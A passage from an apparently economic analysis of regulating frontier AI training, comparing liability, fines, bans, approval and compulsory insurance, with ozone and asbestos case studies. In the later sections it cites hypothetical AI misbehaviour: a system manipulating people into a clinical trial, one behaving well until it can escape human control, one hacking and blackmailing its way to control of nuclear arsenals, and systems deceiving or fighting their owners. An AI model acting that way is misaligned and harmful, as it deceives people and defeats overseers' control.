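His argument concerns fat tails. The tail of a probability distribution covers the extreme outcomes, and it is fat if their probability falls slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $500bn accident, a 0.5% chance of a $1tn accident, and so on, with the probability halving each time the damage doubles. Each step adds another $5bn to the expected harm, so the total has no limit. If the probability instead fell to a tenth each time the damage doubled, the total would be only $6.25bn. The $500bn accident is equally likely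 in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from larger accidents, which nobody has seen.

Weitzman argued that fat tails should be expected because people have to use a limited number of observations, which rarely include extreme events, to estimate how widely outcomes can vary. No amount of ordinary data can rule out that the true spread is much wider than it looks. He showed that this remaining doubt fattens the tail even when the underlying distribution has a thin one. If a loss also hurts people more when they are already poor, as economists usually assume, the amount that society should be willing to give up now for one more sure unit of future consumption becomes infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

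Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude" and considered their crudeness part of his point. His list of other possible catastrophes included pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems", but he thought climate change was more worrying than the rest.

Because nobody can act on an infinite number, Weitzman capped how bad the worst outcome could be, which is roughly like putting a price on the survival of civilization. The resulting finite answer depends heavily on the cap, which is largely a guess. He admitted that he did not know how much more caution his theorem justified, and worried that taking it too literally might stop all progress. The remedies can also have fat tails, and he gave nuclear power and attempts to engineer the climate as examples.

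The economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters, but his *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. His later draft (2010) said these conditions depend on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk. If the distribution's tail is thin enough, or if losses have a ceiling, the expected harm is finite and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

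Weitzman replied to Nordhaus in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). Two years later, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his simple basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. He seems right to put the basic ideas first. Nordhaus's objection is strong against anyone who treats the infinite result as a reason to accept any cost. It is much weaker against the more modest claim that a regulator should not set the probability of disaster to zero merely because it is small and hard to estimate.

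Even the weaker claim does not settle the choice between a penalty and a ban. If the tail makes the expected harm of a training run larger than any gain from it, a charge equal to the expected harm would stop the run, as a ban would. Kaplow and Shavell suspected that many people favour limits because they seem to protect better against a very large harm. They thought this was a mistake, and in theory it is. But a government that cannot estimate the expected harm to within a factor of ten cannot set the charge. It may have to decide directly which risks it will not accept, and forbid them.

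### Ozone

Governments used both instruments against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the century. They tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992. In 1992 they agreed that industrial countries would stop producing CFCs by the start of 1996, except for a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop.

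The United States gave producers and importers of ozone-depleting chemicals tradable allowances, which shrank as the limits tightened. From January 1990 it also charged an excise tax. The basic rate was $1.37 a pound, multiplied by a factor for how much ozone each chemical destroys. The seller of a pound of CFC-113, a solvent with a factor of 0.8, therefore paid about $1.10 in tax. Congress raised the basic rate in steps to $5.35 in 1995. American use of the main CFCs fell from roughly 300,000 tonnes in 1986 to almost nothing in 1996.

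The phase-out caused the last part of this fall. Smugglers were bringing CFCs into the country in the mid-1990s, so some buyers evidently still wanted them badly enough to pay high prices. Once a limit holds use below what buyers want, a moderate tax on top of it mostly takes money that producers would otherwise have earned from the shortage. The tax is more likely to have caused some of the earlier decline. In its first years American use fell faster than the limits required, so the limits for those years cannot explain the whole drop. But companies knew that a phase-out was coming and were already switching to substitutes, and nobody can neatly separate the effect of that knowledge from that of the tax.

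CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so the harm from another tonne depends little on how much one country releases in a given year. Weitzman's formula favours a price when the harm from each extra tonne rises this slowly, so it does not clearly support a limit on CFCs. The better argument for the phase-out was that almost every use did more harm than it would cost to replace, which put the best limit close to zero. Inhalers were an exception because patients needed them and manufacturers did not yet have a good substitute.

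## Choosing when the developer misjudges the risk

Strict liability makes a developer pay after an accident, but the developer decides whether to train the model beforehand, based on its own estimate of the risk. Suppose an accident would cause $500bn of harm, and the developer thinks the risk is 1% when it is really 4%. It expects to pay $5bn in damages, so it goes ahead with a training run worth $10bn. The expected harm is actually $20bn, so society loses $10bn on average. If the developer can pay in full, it will bear that loss itself, but the law will have failed to prevent the accident.

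The mistake matters only if the developer's estimate and the true risk fall on opposite sides of 2%. A developer that estimates a 4% risk at 3% still stops. Overestimating the risk can be costly too, since a developer that mistakes a 1% risk for a 4% one gives up a run that would have left society $5bn better off.

Courts could try to correct for optimism by awarding punitive damages on top of the harm. If developers typically estimate the risk at a quarter of its true level, an award of four times the damage would bring the developer's expected bill for the 4% run back to $20bn. But the larger award would also stop a developer that correctly puts its risk at 1%. No award would deter a developer that thinks an accident is impossible.

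### Whose estimate is better

A ban, or a fee based on the regulator's estimate of the risk, stops even a developer that underestimates the risk. Whether that helps depends on how often the regulator is wrong.

Suppose half of all proposed runs have a 1% risk and half have a 4% risk, and each is worth $10bn. If developers could always tell which was which, society would gain an average of $2.5bn per proposed run under strict liability. If they mistook every 4% run for a 1% run, society would lose an average of $2.5bn per proposed run. Society gains and loses nothing under a total ban, so liability is better than a ban as long as developers recognise more than half of the 4% runs.

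A regulator that examines each run also makes mistakes. Suppose developers mistake 40% of dangerous runs for safe ones, while the regulator lets through 20% of dangerous runs but also blocks half of the safe ones. Society then gains $0.5bn per proposed run under liability and $0.25bn under the regulator's selective ban. The regulator is better at spotting danger but does worse overall because it blocks so many safe runs.

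Developers usually know more about their models than any official does. But they also want to believe that the risk is low, and when several could carry out the same dangerous run, the most optimistic one decides whether it happens. Suppose the true risk is 4%, and five companies each have an independent 20% chance of estimating it at below 2% and going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 67%. A single regulator with the same error rate would allow the run only 20% of the time.

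### When the regulator cannot see what the developer believes

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer and a society that disagree about how harmful an AI system is. The developer can release the system to everyone at once, or test it on a limited number of users and then decide whether to sell it to everyone. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm but also does more harm while it lasts. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the rest of society.

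A tax equal to the damage actually done, which works like strict liability, produces the best outcome if the regulator and the developer hold the same beliefs. A developer who is more optimistic than the regulator expects to pay little tax and releases too much. The regulator can instead charge in advance for the harm it expects. This works for the final release, because the regulator can set no tax on a system it thinks beneficial and a tax equal to the full price of one it thinks harmful. It fails for the trial, because an optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, overvalues it and enrols too many people.

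A made-up example shows why no single tax rate can correct for a developer's misjudgment of the risk. Suppose a system is worth $10bn if a trial clears it for release and nothing otherwise. The regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is safe, while an optimistic developer thinks there is a 90% chance. Including a first million users in the trial would cause $0.4bn of expected harm and raise the chance of a clear result by ten percentage points. Adding a second million would cause the same expected harm but raise the chance by only six points.

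The regulator estimates that the first million users are worth $0.5bn in information and the second million only $0.3bn, so the trial should stop at one million. The optimistic developer values them at $0.9bn and $0.54bn, so it would enroll both even with a tax of $0.4bn per million. A tax of $0.55bn per million would limit it to the first million, but a developer that shares the regulator's beliefs would then not hold a trial.

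Taxing each developer according to its beliefs would solve this, but the regulator cannot observe those beliefs. If it asked, developers would pretend to be more pessimistic than they are to lower their tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either approves the system or requires a trial with a maximum number of users. After seeing the trial results, it either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the example, the regulator would cap the trial at one million users. Both developers want at least that many, so both stop at the cap, and the regulator does not need to know what either believes. The rule also works when a developer could not pay for all the damage it might cause, whereas a tax on actual damage fails in that case too.

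They note that a tax would match the two-stage rule if it jumped at the permitted number and confiscated the revenue of any developer that departed from it. Cooter calls such a penalty a sanction. So their result is that a regulator that distrusts the developer's beliefs has to fix the amount itself, and it can do so with either a fine or a ban.

Guerreiro and colleagues define the best outcome by society's beliefs, which is the weak point of their analysis. If the optimistic developer is right, the rule makes the trial too small and may keep a good system off the market. They also assume that withdrawing a system ends the harm. That is plausible for a chatbot that spreads false information, but an accident during training may leave nothing to withdraw.

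### Disagreement as a reason for liability

In *The case for AI liability*, Weil (2025) argues that disagreement about how dangerous AI is makes liability indispensable. He was replying to Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, who argued that norms around AI were too unsettled for existing liability law and that judges lacked the technical expertise to apply it. In Weil's view, legislators have to agree roughly how dangerous AI is before they can write a safety rule. Officials who approve new systems must be able to tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, while a court only has to deal with the injuries that occur.

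On this view, each company acts on its own judgment of the risk and pays for its own errors. One that is convinced its model is safe may go ahead, and a more worried one can hold back without having to persuade anyone else.

Weil is right that a legislature can pass a liability law without settling how large the risk is, but the law may still work badly if the developer underestimates that risk. A company that underestimates a common harm keeps losing lawsuits until it changes its mind or goes out of business. A company that underestimates a rare disaster doesn't get this correction in time. If the risk is 4% per run, a developer has a 66% chance of completing ten runs without an accident, compared with 90% if the risk is 1%. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely should be only 58% sure of the lower one after ten safe runs, and an overconfident company will probably be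 much surer than that.

The argument for liability is therefore convincing for frequent, moderate harms, such as fraud committed with AI tools. It gets weaker as accidents become rarer and larger. In the extreme case, a company first pays for an error only after it has caused the accident that the public most needed to avoid.

### Does liability reward finding out?

A developer that is unsure of the risk can investigate it before training. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) found that strict liability encourages companies to investigate risks if they can get conclusive evidence at a fixed cost.

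In the training example, suppose the developer thinks that risks of 1% and 4% are equally likely. Its expected damages are $12.5bn, so it gives up the run. If it could first buy a test that revealed the true risk, it would have a 50% chance of learning that the risk is 1% and making $5bn after expected damages. The test is therefore worth $2.5bn to both the developer and society.

But this depends on the developer recognising its own uncertainty. If it is 90% sure that the risk is 1%, the test is worth only $1bn to it, and if it is 99% sure, only $100m. A developer with no doubt would pay nothing. Strict liability therefore gives the most overconfident companies the weakest incentive to investigate. The result also depends on the test giving a clear answer. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) report in *Regulation and responsible innovation* that later research found strict liability to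 be less efficient when an investigation might not produce definite evidence.

A negligence rule can discourage developers from investigating a risk, because evidence of the risk may later become evidence of fault. Suppose a developer that has never looked into the risk can satisfy the courts by following ordinary industry practice. It then keeps its $10bn at either level of risk. If it bought the test and learned that the risk was 4%, going ahead would look reckless, and it would have to give up the run. The test would therefore cost the developer an average of $5bn, plus the price of the test itself. Society would gain $5bn, because the test would turn an average loss of $2.5bn into an average gain of $2.5bn. A developer that understood this would not run the test, and its lawyers might tell its engineers not to put their worries in writing.

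Courts can reduce this problem by judging a company on what it ought to have known, but they would then have to decide which tests a careful company would have run and what those tests would have shown. Weil expects courts to ask much narrower questions. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger or could have been made in a lighter car. He thinks they will likewise ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built the system at all. Under strict liability, a company's ignorance does not help it in court.

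### Why fines and bans can stop firms investigating

Investigating harm also takes resources away from developing the product. OpenAI, for example, promised 20% of its computing resources to a team that worked on long-term risks. Figueroa and colleagues note that the team never received those resources and that the company later disbanded it.

In the model, a company divides its resources between finishing a product and investigating the harm it might do. The regulator acts only once the product is on the market. If anyone has proved how harmful the product is, the regulator can ban it, or allow it and fine the company up to its whole profit. Without proof, the regulator cannot fine the company, but it can investigate for itself or try to ban the product as a precaution. The regulator cares about consumers and ignores profits, so it tends to be too cautious.

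Figueroa and colleagues find that the right mix of fines, bans and budgets can correct this. Fines make the regulator more willing to allow a profitable product, because the money goes to consumers. Limiting the regulator's budget stops it from investigating too much. The regulator should be able to ban a product without proof only if the expected harm exceeds the product's total value to consumers and the company.

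The problem with this mix is that the company stops investigating. Consider a product worth $10bn to consumers and $10bn in profit to its maker, and suppose first that its harm is equally likely to be $5bn or $25bn. The average harm of $15bn is less than the $20bn total benefit, so if nobody knows which figure is right, the product stays on the market and the company keeps its $10bn. Investigating could only hurt the company, because proof that the harm was $25bn would bring a ban and proof that it was $5bn would gain the company nothing.

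Now suppose the harm is equally likely to be $5bn or $45bn. The average is $25bn, so without proof the regulator bans the product. The company again does not investigate, because even if it proved that the harm is only $5bn and got its product back on the market, it would have to pay its whole $10bn profit as a fine. The fine has to be that large because otherwise the regulator would undervalue the product and put too little effort into investigating it.

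A government can get companies to investigate only by making the regulator's decisions worse. It has to allow bans without proof, keep fines below the company's profit and often restrict the regulator's budget. The company then investigates to escape the ban, and keeps some of the profit if it succeeds. In the numerical cases that Figueroa and colleagues worked out, this was worthwhile only when the expected harm was about 80% or more of the product's total value. At that point the company put 38% of its resources into investigation, compared with 43% in the ideal case. When the expected harm is less than the product's value to consumers alone, no combination of these tools makes the company investigate.

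This does not contradict Shavell. Under strict liability, a company pays for an accident whether or not it had investigated. In the later model, the fine depends on proof, so a company can avoid it by not producing any. Figueroa and colleagues also assume that everyone learns what an investigation finds. If companies could hide bad results, the threat of a ban might lead them to investigate and then publish only the good ones.

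A ban that a company can lift by proving safety may even encourage too much investigation. The table compares the rules for a training run worth $10bn whose risk is equally likely to be 1% or 4%, where a test can reveal which. The amounts are averages before subtracting the cost of the test. The last row assumes that the developer owes nothing if an accident happens after approval.

| Rule | What the test is worth to the developer | What it is worth to society |
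|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $2.5bn | $2.5bn |
| Negligence, judged by what the developer knew | −$5bn | $5bn |
| Total ban | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ban that the developer can lift by proving the risk is 1% | $5bn | $2.5bn |

When two companies compete for a market that only one can win, Figueroa and colleagues find that each investigates less than a company without a rival would. In one example, a company on its own devotes 47.5% of its resources to investigation. If luck plays little part in deciding the winner, two competing companies devote none. If luck matters a great deal, each devotes about 31%, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm is slightly higher than with a single company. The race to build frontier AI may resemble either case, and we can't determine which from their model.

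### When nobody knows what the court will require

A developer that may face a negligence suit has to predict how a court will judge its precautions, as well as how large the risk is. Words such as "reasonable" make the court's judgment hard to predict. Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that this vagueness can lead to too little care or too much. Their article *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) also covers the subject.

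Let x be how dangerously a company behaves, B(x) its benefit, L(x) the expected harm to others, and F(x) the probability that a court will find its behaviour unacceptable. A company that pays for all the harm when it loses in court expects to earn

B(x) − F(x) × L(x).

Extra care benefits the company in two ways. It reduces the harm the company may have to pay for, but the company counts only part of that reduction because it might escape liability anyway, which pushes it toward too little care. Extra care also lowers the chance of losing in court, a private benefit on top of the reduction in harm, which pushes the company toward too much care.

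Either effect can be larger. Suppose a developer's run has an expected harm of $5bn, and the developer has a 40% chance of being liable, so it expects to pay $2bn. A safeguard that costs $1bn would cut the expected harm to $3bn, but the court would give it so little weight that the chance of liability would fall only to 38%. The developer's expected bill would drop to $1.14bn. This saving of $0.86bn is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer does not buy it, even though it would reduce the expected harm to others by $2bn.

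Another safeguard also costs $1bn but cuts the expected harm only to $4.5bn. It is conspicuous, and halves the chance of liability to 20%. The developer's expected bill would fall by $1.1bn to $0.9bn, so it buys the safeguard even though it costs twice as much as it is worth to the public. Companies that face vague rules may therefore spend heavily on precautions that look good in court and neglect others that would reduce harm more.

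The usual remedy for uncertain punishment is to set damages at the harm divided by the probability of liability, which here would multiply them by 2.5. Calfee and Craswell showed that this can make matters worse when companies already take too much care, and in some cases the right multiplier is less than one. The multiplier works if companies pay only for the additional harm they caused by falling short of the standard. Strict liability avoids the problem because the developer does not have to guess what the standard is.

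A later article, *Probabilistic Compliance*, looked at how lawyers practice rather than at the theory of ideal deterrence. It concluded that people tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. A ban with a clear, measurable limit therefore has an advantage, but a ban on "unreasonably dangerous" training would leave developers guessing, just as negligence does.

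### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, and builders and shipyards once used it widely for insulation. Breathing in the fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen. Mesothelioma usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure.

The largest manufacturers knew about some of these dangers early. In 1930 a British government study found scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 asbestos textile workers. Five years later the president of Raybestos-Manhattan, an American manufacturer, wrote to the lawyer of its competitor Johns-Manville that the less said about asbestos, the better off they were. From 1936 manufacturers paid for animal experiments at a laboratory in New York State and kept control over publication. The report published in 1951 omitted the tumours the laboratory's director had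 found in mice.

So the leading companies' main mistake was to expect that they would not pay for the harm to their workers and customers, rather than to underestimate the danger. For decades they were right about paying, because most injured employees could claim only modest workers' compensation, and many became ill long after they had left the job. Delay also makes a penalty look small. To a company that discounts the future at 8% a year, $500,000 of damages due in 30 years is equivalent to about $50,000 today. The workers could not demand higher pay for a risk that nobody had told them about.

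This changed in 1973, when a federal appeals court upheld an award to the family of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker who had died of his illnesses. The court ruled that manufacturers had to warn users about the dangers of their products. It also held them to an expert's knowledge and required them to keep up with research and test what they sold, so they could no longer defend themselves by saying they had not looked for the dangers.

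Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982 with about 16,000 lawsuits pending. By 2002, according to the RAND Corporation, about 730,000 people had made claims against at least 8,400 companies, and defendants and insurers had spent about $70bn. More than 70 companies had gone bankrupt by 2004, so many victims received only part of what they were owed.

American use of asbestos peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1973, the year of the Borel decision. It had fallen by more than half by 1980 and by roughly 90% by the late 1980s, all before the government issued a general ban. The lawsuits probably contributed a lot to this decline, because each sale could lead to future claims. But the government had also begun to limit workers' exposure and to prohibit some uses, such as most spraying of asbestos insulation, and the publicity frightened customers. The lawsuits' share of the decline is therefore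 unknown.

Liability was much less successful at preventing the disease. By the time the courts made asbestos expensive, millions of people had breathed it in, and about 2,600 Americans still died of mesothelioma in 2015. An early ban would have saved many of them, but governments did not impose one even when they had evidence. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories from the early 1930s but did not ban the most common type of asbestos until 1999. A regulator has to be better informed than the companies and also willing to act on what it knows.

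In 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to phase out most asbestos products. A federal appeals court overturned most of it two years later, mainly because the agency had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. Congress removed that requirement in 2016. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported, though it gave some of them years to comply. Industry groups challenged the new rule in court. In June 2025 the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but it dropped that plan the next month, so the rule stayed in force and the legal challenge remained unresolved. By 2024, only chlorine manufacturers still used raw asbestos, and they needed a few hundred tonnes a year. Most of the asbestos that still endangers Americans is in old buildings, which the 2024 rule does not cover.

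## Making liability work when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay

A company cannot lose more than it has. If the developer in the training example causes a $500bn accident, it pays its $100bn and goes bankrupt, and the victims bear the other $400bn. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay the full damages a court orders.

The developer takes this into account before it trains the model. At a risk of 4%, it expects to pay $4bn, not the full $20bn of expected harm, so it goes ahead with a run worth $10bn. It cancels the run only if the risk is above 10%, although it should cancel at anything above 2%. A run with a 9% risk would leave the developer $1bn better off on average and society $35bn worse off. Punitive damages after the accident do not help, because a court that tripled the award to $1,500bn would still collect only $100bn.

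*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to avoid dangerous activities or to take care when engaging in them. An injurer with $30,000 loses $30,000 whether the bill is for that amount or for $100,000. An electric utility with $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on making it safe.

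Suppose that $2bn of safeguards would cut the risk of the training run from 4% to 3%. They would reduce the expected harm to other people by $5bn, but would reduce a strictly liable developer's expected payments by only $1bn, so it would not buy them. Shavell found that this problem is smaller under a negligence rule. If the courts require the safeguards, a developer that buys them owes nothing, and so saves the whole $4bn it would otherwise expect to pay. But it then goes ahead with a run whose expected harm is still $15bn.

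The developer also has no financial reason to limit damage beyond $100bn. At a risk of 4%, a shutdown system that reduced the harm from $500bn to $200bn would be worth $12bn to the public and nothing to the company.

A $15bn fine for training still works because the developer can pay it. A fee equal to the expected harm also works if the government collects it before training starts. The problem arises when the whole payment depends on a rare event. Most remedies therefore make the developer pay smaller sums, either in advance or after more frequent events.

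Courts could not award damages for human extinction, since no victims would remain to sue. Weil points out that a lesser catastrophe could also stop the courts from working. The people who run the company would die in an extinction too, which should worry them more than any lawsuit, but only if they believe in the danger. The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey is more concerned about an overconfident company that would still respond to liability for a medium-sized accident than about one that knowingly takes a 5% chance of killing everyone.

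### When fines have a ceiling

Limits on what a company can pay also affect the choice between penalties and prior approval. *Incentives to innovate and social harm* (Immordino, Pagano and Polo, 2011) studies a firm that begins research without knowing whether the result will be harmful. A biotech company, for example, may develop a better seed that turns out to endanger public health.

The firm first decides how much to spend on research, and spending more raises its chance of success. If the research fails, the firm keeps selling its old product. If it succeeds, the firm learns whether the discovery is harmful and decides how far to exploit it. Exploiting it further always brings more profit, and does more damage if the discovery is harmful.

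The government can leave the firm alone or choose among three policies. Under lenient approval, the firm may sell anything the agency has not shown to be harmful. Under strict approval, it may sell only what the agency has shown to be beneficial. Under a penalty regime, it may sell anything, but the agency fines the firm afterwards if it can show the product did harm. The agency has the same chance of finding conclusive evidence before a sale as after it, so neither approval nor fines have an advantage in information.

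Each policy can steer a firm whose research succeeds toward a less harmful use of its discovery, which is called marginal deterrence. It can also make research less profitable, so the firm does less of it, including research that would have turned out well. Immordino and colleagues call this second effect average deterrence.

An example shows how the two effects determine the best policy. Suppose a discovery earns the firm $1bn at full scale. Society gains $5bn, including the firm's profit, if the discovery is beneficial, and loses $2bn if it is harmful. All these amounts shrink in proportion if the firm sells less. The agency has a 50% chance of finding conclusive evidence.

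If there is no limit on fines, approval is never the best policy. An approving agency can only say yes or no, whereas a schedule of fines can charge nothing up to a chosen scale and a ruinous amount beyond it. The agency can therefore get the firm to choose any scale it wants. Let β be the probability that the discovery is harmful, g society's gain from a beneficial one, b its loss from a harmful one and π the firm's profit, all at full scale. The share of full scale that the agency should tolerate for a harmful product is

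(1 − β)/β × (g − b − π)/(2b + π).

With a 50% chance of harm, this comes to 1 × 2/5, or 40%. Society would accept $0.8bn of damage from a product known to be harmful, because the prospect of some profit keeps the firm doing research. If the chance of harm is below about 29%, the formula gives more than 100%, and the best policy is not to intervene.

Rewarding research with permission to do harm seems perverse when the government could subsidise the research instead. Immordino and colleagues rule out subsidies because other agencies usually decide on them. A government that can subsidise research has much less reason to tolerate a product it knows to be harmful.

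Now suppose the fine cannot exceed the firm's profit of $1bn. A firm that sells a harmful product at full scale has a 50% chance of losing that profit, so it expects to keep $0.5bn. It will choose a smaller scale only if it can still earn that much, which takes at least half of full scale, so fines can no longer push it below half. This matters once the chance of harm exceeds about 44%, because the agency would then like to allow less than half.

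| Chance that the discovery is harmful | Best policy if fines have no limit | Best policy if fines cannot exceed the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 29% | Leave the firm alone | Leave the firm alone |
| 29% to 44% | Fines | Fines |
| 44% to 77% | Fines | Fines or lenient approval, which do equally well |
| Above 77% | Fines | Strict approval |

Strict approval is best when harm is most likely because it blocks every harmful product, but it also greatly reduces research. When the chance of harm is 80%, the firm does only a sixth as much research under strict approval as under lenient approval, because it knows that the agency will usually reject its product, even when the product is good but the agency cannot prove it.

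Strict approval becomes best at much lower probabilities of harm as the potential harm grows. If a harmful product would cost society $250bn instead of $2bn, with everything else unchanged, strict approval is best whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 2.6%. The loss is then 50 times the possible gain, as in the training example.

The case for approval is also stronger if courts often acquit firms that did harm, because fines then deter less, and if firms are racing for a patent, because they will do plenty of research anyway. In both respects, frontier AI looks like a better candidate for approval than a typical new product.

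Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful for AI. The first is that a firm can pay only its profit. A developer with $100bn can pay ten times the $10bn it would earn from the training run, and a fine of $100bn would stop the run as long as the state had more than a 10% chance of proving that it was too dangerous. But if the only proof is the accident itself, that chance is 4%, and the developer goes ahead. The second assumption is that evidence is as likely to be found before release as after an accident. A regulator who examines an AI model before release may learn much less about it than a court could after an accident, and approval then either lets through more dangerous models or blocks more safe ones.

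Some evidence suggests that requiring approval discourages research. Immordino and colleagues cite a comparison of drug development in Britain and the United States, which tightened its rules in 1962. Between 1960–61 and 1967–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. The large fall in Britain shows that American regulation was not the only cause, but the comparison found that tighter rules contributed to the American slowdown.

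### Damages for warning accidents

If a developer could not pay for the harm from a catastrophe, courts could make it pay more after smaller accidents that show a catastrophe was possible. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial gets too few volunteers and manipulates some people into taking part. They suffer side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages for the much larger risk the developer took by releasing a system that deceives people to reach its goals.

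In the training example, at a 4% risk, the developer expects to pay $16bn less than the expected harm. Suppose the run also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident of this kind. If the court adds $80bn to the damages for the smaller accident, the developer expects to pay another $16bn. Its expected payment then equals the full $20bn of expected harm, so it cancels the run.

The court needs to know how many smaller accidents happen for each catastrophe, but not how likely the catastrophe was. In the example there are five, so the award for each smaller accident should be a fifth of the $400bn that the developer could never pay, or $80bn. If the safer run has a 1% chance of a catastrophe and a 5% chance of a smaller accident, the same award makes the developer's expected liability $5bn, and the run rightly goes ahead.

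The method fails if smaller accidents are too rare. If they are only as likely as catastrophes, the developer expects to pay $8bn in total even if the court takes its entire $100bn after a smaller accident, so it trains the model. Weil estimates that with 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but that with only ten they probably cannot deal with the most extreme risks. At $12.5m a life, the deaths of eight billion people come to $100,000tn, so for a developer with $100bn the method would work only if there were about a million smaller accidents for every extinction.

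The most dangerous systems may also give the fewest warnings. Weil notes that a system that understood its situation better might behave well until it could escape human control. Most accidents would then come from clumsier systems, and their developers, rather than those of the most dangerous systems, would pay most of the damages.

Paying a large award also makes a company more dangerous. A developer that has paid $80bn has $20bn left, so it would carry out its next $10bn run at any risk below 50%. The government would have to stop it from training again until it had rebuilt its assets or bought insurance.

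Weil's proposal applies only when somebody has suffered an injury that a court can compensate. A common objection, that liability is for harms and not for risks and so nobody can sue over a near miss, misreads the proposal. But the objection does apply to some of the most alarming cases. McCluskey imagines an AI that hacks and blackmails its way to apparent control of several nuclear arsenals before its developers shut it down, without clear harm to anyone innocent. He would set the penalty at $10bn, give or take a factor of ten. A fine is the natural way to collect it, since a state can punish a dangerous act without finding a victim. The state would then have to define in advance which incidents count and find out when they happen, which is much closer to regulation than to a lawsuit.

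American courts could not easily adopt Weil's proposal on their own. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing the amount on a disaster that did not happen. A legislature would probably have to authorize such damages, and it would have to do so before the first warning accident for developers to take the threat into account.

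### Making developers buy insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. Full cover for the 4% run would cost at least $20bn, and $16bn of that would pay for damage the developer could otherwise leave its victims to bear. If the government requires full cover for training and the insurer knows the risk, the premium moves the dividing line back to 2%.

Insurance also helps when the developer underestimates the risk, because the developer must pay a premium before training starts, and that premium is based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's.

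Insurance can also make a company more careful, but this depends on the insurer being able to observe the company's precautions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1m of damage. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000, because he can lose only his $100,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000. If he then lowers the risk to 0.9%, an insurer that can observe his precautions will cut the premium by $500. Without insurance, the same reduction in risk would save him only $100.

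If the insurer cannot observe precautions, requiring insurance can make things worse. In another of Shavell's examples, a person with $50 could do $100 of damage, and could cut the risk from 15% to 10% by taking precautions that cost $2.49. He takes them because they save him $2.50 on average. If he has to buy insurance, he has less than $50 left to lose after paying the premium, so the precautions are no longer worth it to him, although they would still save others $5 on average.

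Insurance works better for deciding which training runs go ahead than for making developers careful during them. An insurer can easily check whether a developer has installed secure hardware or run a required test, but has a much harder time seeing whether engineers follow up worrying results or explain them away.

The government could instead require companies to have enough money of their own to cover the harm before they train frontier models. The developer's own money would still be at stake, so it would keep its incentive to be careful. But a requirement of $500bn would exclude almost everyone, including companies that would willingly pay the expected harm. The government could also make a parent company or major investors liable. If they could contribute another $400bn, the dividing line would return to 2% without any insurance, and they would have a reason to supervise the developer.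 Shavell's 1986 list of remedies also includes prison, which can deter people who have no more money to lose.

### Liability for runaway AI

In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson proposed special liability rules for what AI researchers call "foom", in which an AI system improves itself so fast that nobody can control it. He would multiply the damages once for each of eight warning signs that contributed to an accident, such as the system deceiving people, improving itself or fighting its owners for control. With a multiplier of two, the developer would owe 32 times the harm for an accident to which five signs contributed. A developer would also have to show, through insurance if necessary, that it could pay.

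McCluskey first thought this would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI. He later supported it as a modest improvement on any likely ban or pause, and suggested that the most ambitious AI companies should carry cover for $10bn to $100bn of damage. He argued that whoever has to pay for accidents has a better reason to study them than politicians or industry committees do, and that the rule is less likely to protect established companies or permanently stifle a good technology. He guessed that liability would provide about a tenth of the ideal incentive.

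He then imagined how the rule might turn out if countries agreed on it. He described his probabilities as vague intuitions.

| Outcome | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers refuse to cover the research, courts keep raising expected damages, and governments suppress unauthorised work |
| Leaky ban | 55% | Large training runs stop for one to five years, while reckless developers find ways around the definition of risky research |
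| The hoped-for result | 10% | Insurers first ask for more than $10bn, then $5bn and later $3bn, as companies spend a year or two on safety |
| Oligopoly | 10% | A few large companies buy cover, perhaps for $10bn each, and insurers teach them little about safety |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies insure themselves or pay up, and the rule changes little |

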